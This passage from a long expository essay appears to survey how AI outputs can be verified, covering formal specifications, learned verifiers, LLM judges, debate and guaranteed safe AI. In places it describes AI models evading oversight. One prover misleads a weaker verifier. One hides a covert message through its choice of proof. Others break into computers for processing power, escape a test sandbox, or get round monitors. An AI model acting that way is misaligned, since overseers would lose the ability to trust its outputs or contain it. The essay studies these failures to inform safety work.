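Another verifier can't simply check that the formal statement matches what the student meant, because it would need an exact version of her meaning, which the translation was supposed to supply. A second AI model can compare her wording with the formal statement and may catch many errors, but no theorem limits how often it will be wrong. A developer who supplies both models also controls both the translation and the review.

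Proof-carrying code avoided this problem because the supplier of the code provided the proof but not the specification. Similarly, the less of the specification an AI system writes itself, the less the user has to trust its developer.

### Reading, testing and comparing specifications

A defender of checkable answers can reply that reading a statement is much easier than reading a proof. Experts can check the one-line definition of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean's library without following any of Alpöge's proof, and the model played no part in writing that definition.

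This reply is strong for well-known theorems because the one line refers to definitions, such as that of the zeta function, that many people already use and have examined. New software has no such library of definitions. In the proof checker by Appel and colleagues, the specification took up more than two-thirds of the trusted lines, so reading the statement meant reading most of those lines. A short theorem can also depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them changes its meaning. An error in a shared library's definition affects every result built on it.

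Many people can share the work of reading, and each statement needs to be checked only once. Meta's textbooks are evidence that this works, since Lean users exposed the faults soon after the announcement. But they did so because the claim was public and surprising. At five minutes each, reading all 45,000 declarations would take one person about 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. The student's question may interest nobody but her. A company may want to keep its specification secret, so only its own staff could read it.

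A user who can't read Lean could ask for the statement to be translated back into English, but this helps only if the translation is faithful. A model that wrote "prime" instead of "odd" in Lean might repeat the user's original question when asked to translate the statement. Bastounis and colleagues make the same objection to translating Lean proofs into ordinary language, because somebody still has to establish that the two versions agree.

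Testing a specification on examples requires less expertise. For the sorting program, the programmer can check which outputs her specification allows for the input [3, 1, 3]. It should accept [1, 3, 3] and reject [3, 1, 3], [1, 3] and the empty list. The version that requires only an ordered list accepts the empty list, which makes the fault obvious. She needs no program or proof for this test, so she can run it before the model starts work.

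Examples reveal only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. A programmer who tests plain numbers won't discover what happens to two customers called Smith, and she can't learn from any choice of outputs that the specification has no limit on running time. Some statements can't be tested this way. The Navier–Stokes theorem is about the existence of a certain fluid flow, and nobody can type in a few flows to check whether the formal version treats them correctly. Mathematicians can instead try to prove simple consequences that should follow from a definition. This catches many mistakes, but only those that affect the chosen consequences.

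The remaining reply is to have two people or models formalise the question separately, then prove that their versions are equivalent. V can check that proof, so nobody has to judge whether the versions match. If each version is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question in 400, and the two wrong versions would still have to be equivalent to pass.

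But translation errors are often related. Two copies of the same model are likely to misread a sentence in the same way, and even unrelated translators can be misled by the same ambiguity. Suppose the student asks how many natural numbers are less than 10. Her textbook starts the natural numbers at 1, so the right answer for her is 9, but Lean starts them at 0. Two translators who both use Lean's natural numbers will produce equivalent statements, and V will accept a proof that the answer is 10.

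The method can also fail in the other direction. When a prover can't show that two specifications are equivalent, either they differ or the proof is too hard, and *CLEVER* suggests that such proofs are often hard for models. Someone then has to read both versions to find out. If the prover finds an input on which they disagree, the user can decide which result she wanted. The student, for example, doesn't need to know any Lean to say whether she counts 0.

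## Questions for which no exact verifier exists

Once the student says whether she counts 0, her question has one exact meaning. But many questions people ask AI models can't be stated in a form that a program can check, however carefully the user words them.

### Which questions a program can check

| Kind of question | Example | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Computation or theorem | What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462? | The answer itself |
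| Program with a specification | Does this program sort every list? | A proof that the program meets the specification |
| Claim about the world | How likely is this borrower to repay? | Whether the figure follows from recorded data |
| Ambiguous request | What should I say to my professor? | Nothing, until somebody fixes the meaning |
| Judgement of value | Should the town build a library or a park? | Only calculations and logical steps within the argument |

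Suppose a model gives a borrower a 70% chance of repaying. Kang and Kim argue that no verifier can settle such a claim, because the true probability depends on the world and not on mathematical definitions. Seeing whether the borrower repays doesn't settle it either, since about three in ten such borrowers would default even if the figure were right. A program can check that the figure follows from the bank's records by a stated method, but not that the records are accurate or that this borrower resembles past ones.

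The question about the professor comes from Gozon and Tian, who say, without giving a figure, that many practical questions are ambiguous. Some ambiguous requests become checkable once the user explains what she wants, but judgements of value mostly don't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes preferences, creative work and contested judgements from its guarantees because they have no usable condition for being true.

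### Why one example settles some claims and not others

The answers to some exact questions are much harder to verify than others. Suppose a company wants to know whether its program has an exploit, an input that makes the program do something forbidden. If a model finds one, anybody can confirm it by running the program on that input. But if the model finds nothing in a million attempts, the company has ruled out only the inputs the model tried.

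Kang and Kim trace the difference to the logical form of the two claims. Let R(a, w) be a check that always finishes, where a is a problem and w is a candidate solution. The claim that some candidate passes,

∃w R(a, w),

is a Σ₁ statement. One successful w, called a witness, settles it. The claim that no candidate passes,

∀w ¬R(a, w),

is a Π₁ statement, and no finite list of failed candidates settles it unless the list is known to be complete. "This theorem has a proof" and "this program has an exploit" are both Σ₁. "This program has no exploit" is Π₁.

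No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has an exploit. For any program M, one can build a new program that runs M in a harmless simulation and deletes the user's files if M stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that could recognise every unsafe program could also determine whether M stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every M.

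A sound verifier of safety is therefore always incomplete, meaning that some safe programs have no certificate it would accept. If every safe program had one, a computer could take any program and alternate between searching for an exploit and searching for a certificate. One search would eventually succeed, because every program is either unsafe or safe. The computer could then decide safety for every program, which no algorithm can do.

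A better model doesn't remove this limit, because Kang and Kim's result about searches for proofs also applies to searches for exploits. If a search with a limited number of attempts missed only finitely many unsafe programs, the search and a table of those programs would together decide every case, which is impossible. So the search must miss infinitely many of them.

People can still prove that particular programs are safe. Suppose a program starts with x = 0, keeps adding 2, and must never reach a power of 5. A billion correct steps don't rule out a later violation. But x starts even, each step keeps it even, and every power of 5 is odd, so x can never reach one, however long the program runs. Kang and Kim describe the general method, which is to find an invariant that holds at the start, stays true after each step, and rules out a violation.

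Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a program could check every state a computer can reach. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so in practice the company still needs a proof.

A failed search also does more harm in security than in mathematics, where only the effort is lost. A company that finds no exploit may go on using an unsafe program. Kang and Kim give the example of the isolated environment in which OpenAI tested its agents in July 2026. The environment had passed its own tests, but the agents got out through the component that fetched software packages, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

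### Complexity and provability

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims to have found another limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string has a complexity close to its own length.

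In Hasan's set-up, x records an input, an AI system's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output obeys the policy. T is a formal theory that proves only true statements, can express statements about P and K, and has proofs that a machine can list one after another. The theorem is that for every large enough n, T proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

To see why, suppose T proved such statements for arbitrarily large n. For a given n, a program could then search T's proofs for the first one showing that K(x) > n for some x, and print that x. The program takes a fixed number of bits c, plus about log n bits to write down n, so K(x) is at most roughly c + log n, which is less than n when n is large. But T proves only true statements, so K(x) is also greater than n, a contradiction.

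Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of strings obey the policy, so there are compliant cases of arbitrarily high complexity. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. T fails to prove the combined statement because it can't prove that x is complex, but it may still prove that x obeys the policy. Suppose the input and output are whole numbers with the same number of digits, and the policy is that the output must not exceed the input. Just over half of all such pairs comply, and most pairs of long numbers have high complexity. A program can still certify every compliant pair by comparing the digits. The same is true of any policy that a finite calculation can test, as long as T contains enough arithmetic to reproduce the calculation.

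Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. His theorem allows this, but his conclusion would rule it out, since the cases it describes would have no proof in T. Some policies, such as the policy that a program must have no exploit, do have compliant cases with no proof. This is because no algorithm can decide those policies, not because the cases are complex.

### Exact verifiers that are impractical

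For some questions, an exact verifier exists but is too awkward to use. Gozon and Tian warn that even when users' questions resemble a model's training text, the proofs may look quite different from that text, as they do in the sum-check protocol. A proof format made for one task can be much simpler, such as the two coefficients that prove a greatest common divisor, but someone has to invent the format and prove that its verifier is sound.

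Producing a proof takes extra time, which may be worthwhile for circuit design, but few people would wait or pay for one when they ask a casual question.

### Verifiers that learn

Where nobody can write a verifier, researchers have tried to train one. In 2021, Anil and colleagues introduced prover–verifier games, in which one neural network sends a message supporting an answer and another learns to use that message to judge the answer. Kirchner and colleagues trained language models in such games in 2024. *Neural Interactive Proofs* reports that the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also found the resulting solutions easier to check.

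*Neural Interactive Proofs* also shows that success in the original game doesn't guarantee a valid proof system. The two networks can reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, even though a cheating prover could still fool the verifier. The paper proposes a game with several rounds, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then does its best against it. Each side is judged by its worst case instead of its average. The approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems, because soundness is also defined by fixing the verifier first and then letting any prover try to fool it.

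Training may not reach such an equilibrium, however. The researchers tested their method on Python programming problems described in ordinary language. For each problem, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both learned over eight rounds of training. The verifier's accuracy was about 11% higher than when trained alone.

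Part of that gain may come from a weak comparison. When the researchers changed the training method to stop verifiers from rejecting too often, the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate. They also measured how often a verifier got the same program wrong in all ten attempts. This measure is closer to a worst-case test, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers the researchers had trained.

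A learned verifier may therefore work well on average, but nobody has proved that it resists every prover. The researchers write that their work should not be understood as "guaranteeing safety". They add that this kind of training teaches a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier, a skill that could carry over to misleading people.

### Language models as judges

It is simpler to ask an existing language model whether an answer is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites research from 2023 which found that model judges mostly agree with human preferences, but are biased by an answer's position and length and favour answers they wrote themselves. A prover can exploit these biases.

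*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests whether questioning helps. One language model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separately checkable claims. Another language model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. When challenged, the prover must defend the claim and may change its answer. The exchange ends in rejection if the verifier reaches no verdict in 12 turns. The researchers treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

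They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many subjects.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Share accepted unchanged | Right among these | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
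| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA, the verifier's verdict helps predict whether an answer is right for the first two pairs. On the harder test, the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than those it did not accept, although the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all.

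A weak verifier can still catch some errors. In chemistry, GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 16% of the answers, but all of those were right. The researchers explain that a verifier can detect a wrong sign or a step that doesn't follow without knowing the answer. It is much less likely to detect a false claim that the prover states confidently.

A simpler method did at least as well. The researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept the answer only if all eight responses agreed. They kept 72% of the answers, and 91.5% of those were right. This took eight model calls per question instead of about three. The two approaches make partly different mistakes, so combining them helps. On the 107 questions where the answer passed both a stricter form of the dialogue and the unanimous vote, 96.3% of the answers were right.

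Sedoc and colleagues say that the protocol reveals, without an answer key, when questions are too hard for the verifier. But they detect this from the difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers, which nobody can calculate without knowing which answers are right. A user with new questions would see Haiku accept some answers and reject others, just as it did on the easier test.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by the same three researchers, reports how often the verifier was fooled. Of the 47 GPQA questions on which Sonnet's first answer was wrong, Haiku accepted that answer unchanged on 7, or 14.9%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 28%. On Humanity's Last Exam it accepted 32.1% of the wrong first answers and only 25.0% of the right ones. (For this pair on GPQA, the paper's other figures differ from those in the table: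 Haiku accepted 55% of answers unchanged, and 93.5% of these were right.)

The researchers also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on purpose. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model. Haiku accepted Sonnet's unintentional mistakes more often, but those were concentrated on questions that were probably hard for Haiku too, whereas the deliberately wrong answers covered all 198 questions, including the easy ones.

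These percentages describe only one prover following two instructions on one test, so they are not soundness errors. A developer could train a prover against Haiku until it found arguments that Haiku nearly always accepts.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Suppose they disagree about the sum of a million numbers. The first model states a total for each half of the list, and the second says which half is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. If the first model's original total is wrong, an honest opponent can always point to a wrong half, so the judge never has to add up the list.

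*Neural Interactive Proofs* lists debate as reaching PSPACE in theory, the same class as interactive proofs with one prover. It also describes a 2024 result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues showing that, under suitable assumptions, a verifier needs only a constant number of human judgements to check any polynomial-time computation that has to consult human judgement. The result extends checking to some questions without a purely mathematical answer, but it treats the human judgements as correct by definition.

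The judge in a debate also needs at least one debater who is able and willing to expose false claims, whereas a sound verifier rejects them even if every prover is dishonest. If the same developer supplies both debaters, they may share a blind spot or cooperate to deceive the judge.

Experiments give debate limited support. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that judges do worse with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human judges, many errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. But as *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did only slightly better with debate than alone.

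### People as verifiers

People are the oldest substitute for an exact verifier. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. He suggests that more independent readers increase confidence but never provide certainty, because they may all have made a mistake.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out what a fallible person can still guarantee. Suppose she performs a check correctly with probability at least c, and a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q. The claim fails whenever she performs the check correctly and the check exposes the fault, so it passes with probability at most

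1 − c(1 − q).

She accepts the claim only if it passes enough checks in a row to bring the product of these bounds below a chosen limit. The theorem holds even if the model adapts its replies to her earlier questions.

For example, a model might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser might check randomly chosen requirements against the records. If one of 100 requirements fails, q is 0.99, and with c at 0.9 the bound for each check is 0.991. The chance that a schedule with a conflict passes 20 checks could then be as high as 83%, and the organiser would need 332 checks to get it below 5%. A program could check all 100 requirements, so the calculation matters mainly for claims whose individual checks need a person.

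Longer reviews, like repeated runs of V, also make true claims less likely to be accepted. If an honest model answers a question adequately with probability a, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after K checks is only (ac)ᴷ. There may be no number of checks that keeps both kinds of error low enough.

Several small checks can nevertheless catch errors more reliably than one large one. A person checking a product of two matrices (tables of numbers) could multiply them again, or multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this shorter test at most half the time. In the paper's example, a wrong product passes all five short tests with probability at most 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for one full multiplication in which the person may make a mistake. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions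 about how demanding each task is. If full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, its figure would fall to 3.4%.

The study had no human participants, so the value of c is unknown. To preserve the guarantee, c would have to hold against every model, including one that gives accurate replies in a form designed to confuse the reader. An average success rate among volunteers would not show that it does. The paper also cites a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

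### Checking part of an answer

Many answers contain a part that a program can check exactly. For example, a model asked how much $10,000 will be worth in ten years may assume a return of 7% a year and answer $19,672. A verifier can confirm that this figure follows from the assumed return, but no program can confirm that the return will be 7%.

Quotations are easy to check because a program can compare them with the source letter by letter. But if the source says that a drug is "not considered safe for children", a model can quote "considered safe for children" and pass. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that checking a source doesn't show the source is right.

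Partial checking still helps. Suppose an answer is right only if ten statements are all true. Nine are each true 95% of the time and the tenth 60% of the time, all independently. The whole answer is then right about 38% of the time. If V confirms the nine, the figure rises to 60%, but checking those nine further cannot raise it more.

A user who sees that nine statements have been verified may trust the unverified tenth more than she did before. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a related effect in a 2024 study of fact-checking, in which explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. A dishonest model could exploit this by surrounding one false premise with correct but unnecessary calculations.

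Software can reduce the risk by attaching V's verdict to a conditional statement instead of the whole answer, such as "if the return is 7% a year, $10,000 grows to $19,672 in ten years." V can check that entire statement, and the user can see that she still has to decide whether to believe the 7%.

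## From correct outputs to a safety argument

A system can give correct answers and still be dangerous. Before an AI system takes control of a power station's valves, the operators need to know both what it will do and whether its calculations are right. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, developers support claims about a system's behaviour with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a train's brakes will fail less than once in a billion hours. Narrower claims about the parts, the software and the maintenance support it, and each needs its own evidence, such as a test result, a calculation or a proof.

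In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to make a positive case that their systems are safe. Testers may overlook failures that users or attackers find later. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day.

In the paper's simplest numerical example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass the same test 37% of the time. They add that the conclusion may stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

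### Where soundness stops

For an AI model whose answers V checks, a safety argument would have to connect four claims:

1. V accepted this output.
2. The output is correct.
3. Acting on the output does no harm.
4. The system is safe.

If V is sound and the specification matches what the user meant, the first claim supports the second, up to the soundness error. Soundness does not support the later steps, because its definition covers a question, an answer and a prover, but not how people use the answer or what else the prover does. The third claim depends on the consequences of using a correct answer. The fourth covers everything the system does, including actions that produce no answer.

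### Harm from correct answers

Suppose a security researcher and a thief each ask a model for an input that makes a certain program reveal its passwords. The model finds one, and V runs the program on it and accepts. Both now have the same correct answer, and the thief knows it will work without testing it. If V receives only the program and the input, it must return the same verdict whether the person plans to report the flaw or exploit it.

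Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about inputs and outputs from specifications about inputs and outcomes. The thief's answer meets the first kind but would violate a sensible version of the second. A specification that covers more of the input can still prevent some harm. V could require a digital signature from the program's owner, which the thief couldn't supply. A machine that makes DNA could refuse any sequence on a list of known pathogens. But a researcher with the owner's permission could still sell the flaw, and someone could still make a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

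A model can also do harm through its choice among correct answers. Suppose a company asks for the cheapest delivery schedule, and 1,000 schedules tie for the lowest cost. The model could always choose the one that gives the most work to a firm its developer owns. V would accept that schedule because no other is cheaper.

The company could add a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the schedule that comes first alphabetically. That would leave the model no choice of schedule, but the model would also have to prove that no earlier schedule is as cheap, which may be much harder than finding one good schedule. A request such as "write a program that sorts this list" has unlimited correct answers, and the user can rule out only the differences she thinks of.

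Even when only one answer is correct, the model may be able to choose among proofs. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and the coefficients −3 and 7 prove it. Adding 22 to the first coefficient and subtracting 51 from the second gives another valid proof, because 22 · 1071 = 51 · 462, and the model can repeat this step indefinitely. By choosing one of 1,024 such proofs, it could send a hidden ten-bit message to somebody who knows the code. Nora Ammann lists hidden effects of this kind among the objections she discusses in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In this example, a stricter specification solves the problem. If V accepts only a first coefficient between 0 and 21, the only valid proof is 19 and −44.

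### Effects that the verifier doesn't see

Many AI models can now run code and use the internet while answering. Suppose a user asks such a model to factor a large number, and the model breaks into other people's computers to get enough processing power. V multiplies the factors, gets the original number and accepts. No specification of the factors can rule out the break-ins, because a calculation on legitimately obtained computers would have produced the same factors.

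A specification of the process could exclude it. V would then check a record of everything the model did, and reject the answer if any action broke the rules. The record must be complete, and the model must be unable to alter it. A proof of inference is not enough, because it shows that a given set of weights turns a question into an answer, but not that the computer did nothing else in the meantime.

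Another solution is to restrict what a model can do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it can only add proved facts to a library. They argue that such a system would have no way to meaningfully affect the outside world and little reason to seek power. This protection depends on the system's isolation, so the builders have to show that it has no other connection to the outside.

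The same problem arises for any action that bypasses V. For example, an office assistant may submit all its calculations to V and then send an email that no program checks. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor, a program that watches another program and blocks forbidden steps, can block only what passes through it. If there are only a few ways out and the designers can list them, they can check each one. Otherwise they have to prove that nothing gets past the monitor, which is a claim about all cases, just like the claim it replaces, that the program is safe.

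### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious response is to verify what the system's outputs do to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call this guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
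3. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The AI system never acts on the world directly, because the verifier has to approve its outputs first. Dalrymple was then working at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

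Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a line that it must not cross. Once a second, an AI model proposes a new speed in whole metres per second, at most 1 above or below the current speed. The robot then travels that many metres. Let D be the distance to the line in metres and v the current speed. The world model consists of these rules of motion, and the specification is that D never falls below 0.

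It isn't enough to check that the robot hasn't crossed the line yet. A robot that is one metre away and moving at 5 metres per second hasn't crossed it, but can't stop in time. If the robot brakes as hard as it can, it travels another

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + ... + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

metres. The verifier therefore approves a proposed speed only if, after the next second, the robot will still satisfy

D ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

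This condition is an invariant, and it meets the three requirements for a proof of safety:

- It holds at the start. The robot starts at rest in front of the line, so the right-hand side is 0.
- Every permitted step preserves it. The verifier refuses all steps that would break it. Braking always passes, so the robot never runs out of permitted moves.
- It rules out a violation. The right-hand side is never negative, so D can't be either.

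Suppose the robot is 20 metres from the line and moving at 5 metres per second. If the AI model proposes 6 metres per second, the robot would end up 14 metres from the line and need 15 metres to stop, so the verifier rejects the proposal. If the model proposes staying at 5, the robot would end up 15 metres away and need 10 metres to stop, so the verifier accepts it. The proof covers every possible series of proposals, so it holds regardless of how the AI model works, whether anyone understands it, or whether it is trying to cross the line.

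### Allowing for uncertainty

If the floor may be slippery, the designers can assume that the robot slides up to one extra metre in every second that it moves, without predicting how far it will slide. Stopping from 5 metres per second then takes up to 14 metres instead of 10. When the robot is 20 metres from the line, the verifier will let it keep its speed for one more second, instead of the two it would allow on a dry floor. The robot is slower, but the guarantee now covers every floor on which it slides no more than a metre each second.

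The designers may not be certain even of that. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the system provably meets its specification according to the world model, the probability that it does so in reality for n steps is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and the robot takes one step per second, this guarantees at least 99.6% for an hour and about 92% for a day. For 30 days, the guarantee falls to about 7%. The robot may do much better, but the calculation doesn't show that it will.

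One remedy is to approve the system for a short period and verify it again before each renewal. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and, if any appear, handing control to a simpler backup system. Just switching the system off may be dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, needs to reach a safe place first.

The approach could make outside oversight easier, because regulators and the public could examine and dispute the specification and the world model. Developers could also reuse both for new AI systems, whereas a set of safety tests costs money each time. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide what level of risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation.

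They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide. A verifier at level 1 is ad hoc testing, and one at level 10 produces a proof short enough for people to read and check. Only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. A specification at level 7, the highest, encodes everything people might want in every situation. The robot needs far less than that, but a general-purpose assistant might need something close to it.

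### What people would have to understand

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proof is the only sure way to control AI systems more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. In their plan, AI systems write proof-carrying code, and hardware runs only that code. They expect neural networks to help discover such programs, but think most of the networks themselves are too messy to verify and run.

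Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people don't need to understand the proofs, only the specification and the program that checks the proofs. That program can be short. One checker for Metamath, a proof language that can express ordinary mathematics, has about 300 lines of Python. AI systems may write the code and the proofs, but not the checker, and people keep control of the specification.

This is a good answer to the worry about proofs. Someone can follow the robot's invariant in a few minutes without knowing anything about the AI model that proposes the speeds. But they have to know what the world model assumes about the floor, because the guarantee doesn't cover a floor more slippery than that. That assumption fits in one sentence, but a specification covering a power grid and its users would be far longer, and people would have to understand all of it.

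Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that proof is the only way on a theorem of Gödel's, by which a statement that has no proof is false in at least one mathematical model of the theory. Because computers have finitely many states, they infer that somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof. This is right in principle, but for a modern computer the only proof may be a list of states too long for anyone to write out. If researchers fail to find a proof, the system may have a flaw or may just be hard to analyse.

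Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with properties that are useful and easy to state, rather than with "don't harm humans". One example is that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

### Modelling the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the software wouldn't make it fail, but the guarantee didn't cover a defective transistor in the computer or the success of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would lower the share of failures from about 50% to about 40%.

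The difficulty is greater in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. But Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

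A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this unfair because the proposals also include narrower checks, such as machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. The objection holds for those checks, which only have to compare a sequence with a list. But Dickson is right that the proposal to limit the risk from any sequence would need a model of biology that nobody has.

Omohundro replies in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the basic laws of physics for everyday conditions are already known, and that engineers derive their own models from them. Other commenters dispute how far this helps. One says engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and rely on measurements where they can't derive the result. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule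 is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can give 50 degrees as the upper limit for a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, and the guarantee is sound if that limit is right. Using limits also reduces the need for complete data about the starting conditions. The slippery floor is an example of such a model.

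She also answers the criticism that guarantees will cover only short periods. In one design, a capable AI controller works alongside a simpler, trusted backup. The verifier has to show only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after each of the AI controller's next few steps, not that the AI controller will be safe forever. The rule for the robot works the same way, because it always leaves enough room to brake.

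These replies are convincing for systems whose behaviour has known limits. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is weaker evidence. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that modelled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and it played well enough to beat most people. But she notes that the simplification has no certified limit on its error, so it can't support a guarantee.

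The method is hardest to apply when safety depends on what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier could require safety under all of them. Somebody may do something outside a small set, but if the set includes everything a person might do after reading a chatbot's advice, hardly any advice passes, because someone could misuse almost any of it.

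Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems are ever to become seriously dangerous, because such systems would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans. That doesn't follow, because a safety proof has to cover every output that the verifier might approve, whereas an attacker only needs to predict how one plan will turn out.

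Their more general reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. A developer who relies on tests, for example, assumes that future use will resemble the tests. A world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can check them for mistakes.

### Defining harm

Even a perfect prediction of the consequences doesn't show whether they are harmful. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Anyone writing a specification against misinformation would have to decide whether, and in what settings, such a photograph counts.

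Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague. Designers can replace it with something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a system that strongly optimizes for fewer complaints may learn to make complaining difficult. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Designers can also forbid more than necessary, for example by requiring that the system have no incentive to influence anything outside itself. That may be safe, but it rules out much of what people want an AI system for.

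A commenter on Dickson's essay shows that the problem remains even when only software is involved. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because that is a statement about the program itself. It is much harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in some database server on the internet. Each message it sends may look harmless, but the proof would have to account for every flaw in every system that might receive one.

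Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental as well as practical limits. The paper shows that even simplified versions of one task, in which an AI system verifies its own meaning, are NP-complete. A fast general solution is therefore unlikely, although a solution that someone else has found can still be checked quickly. The difficulty of defining harm is a more serious problem, because a certificate is useless until people agree on what it should certify.

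Not all critics reject the approach. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification and favours trying several approaches at once, but that the claims in many papers are substantially overstated. Ammann says only that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, not that it will succeed or remove every risk.

Omohundro also accepts that verified infrastructure has a limit. When a commenter suggests that an AI system could build its own computers and factories in a hidden place, where no verified hardware would restrain it, Omohundro calls the issue "potentially huge" and says that his designs for a safe future require all AI systems to run on one proven infrastructure. A proof cannot make every country and company use that infrastructure, so somebody would have to persuade or force them.

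### Where risk remains after a proof

Kang and Kim identify four places where risk remains after a verifier has accepted the designers' proof that a system is safe.

| Where risk remains | How it could undermine the robot's guarantee |
|---|---|
| The verifier | A bug makes the proof checker accept an invalid proof |
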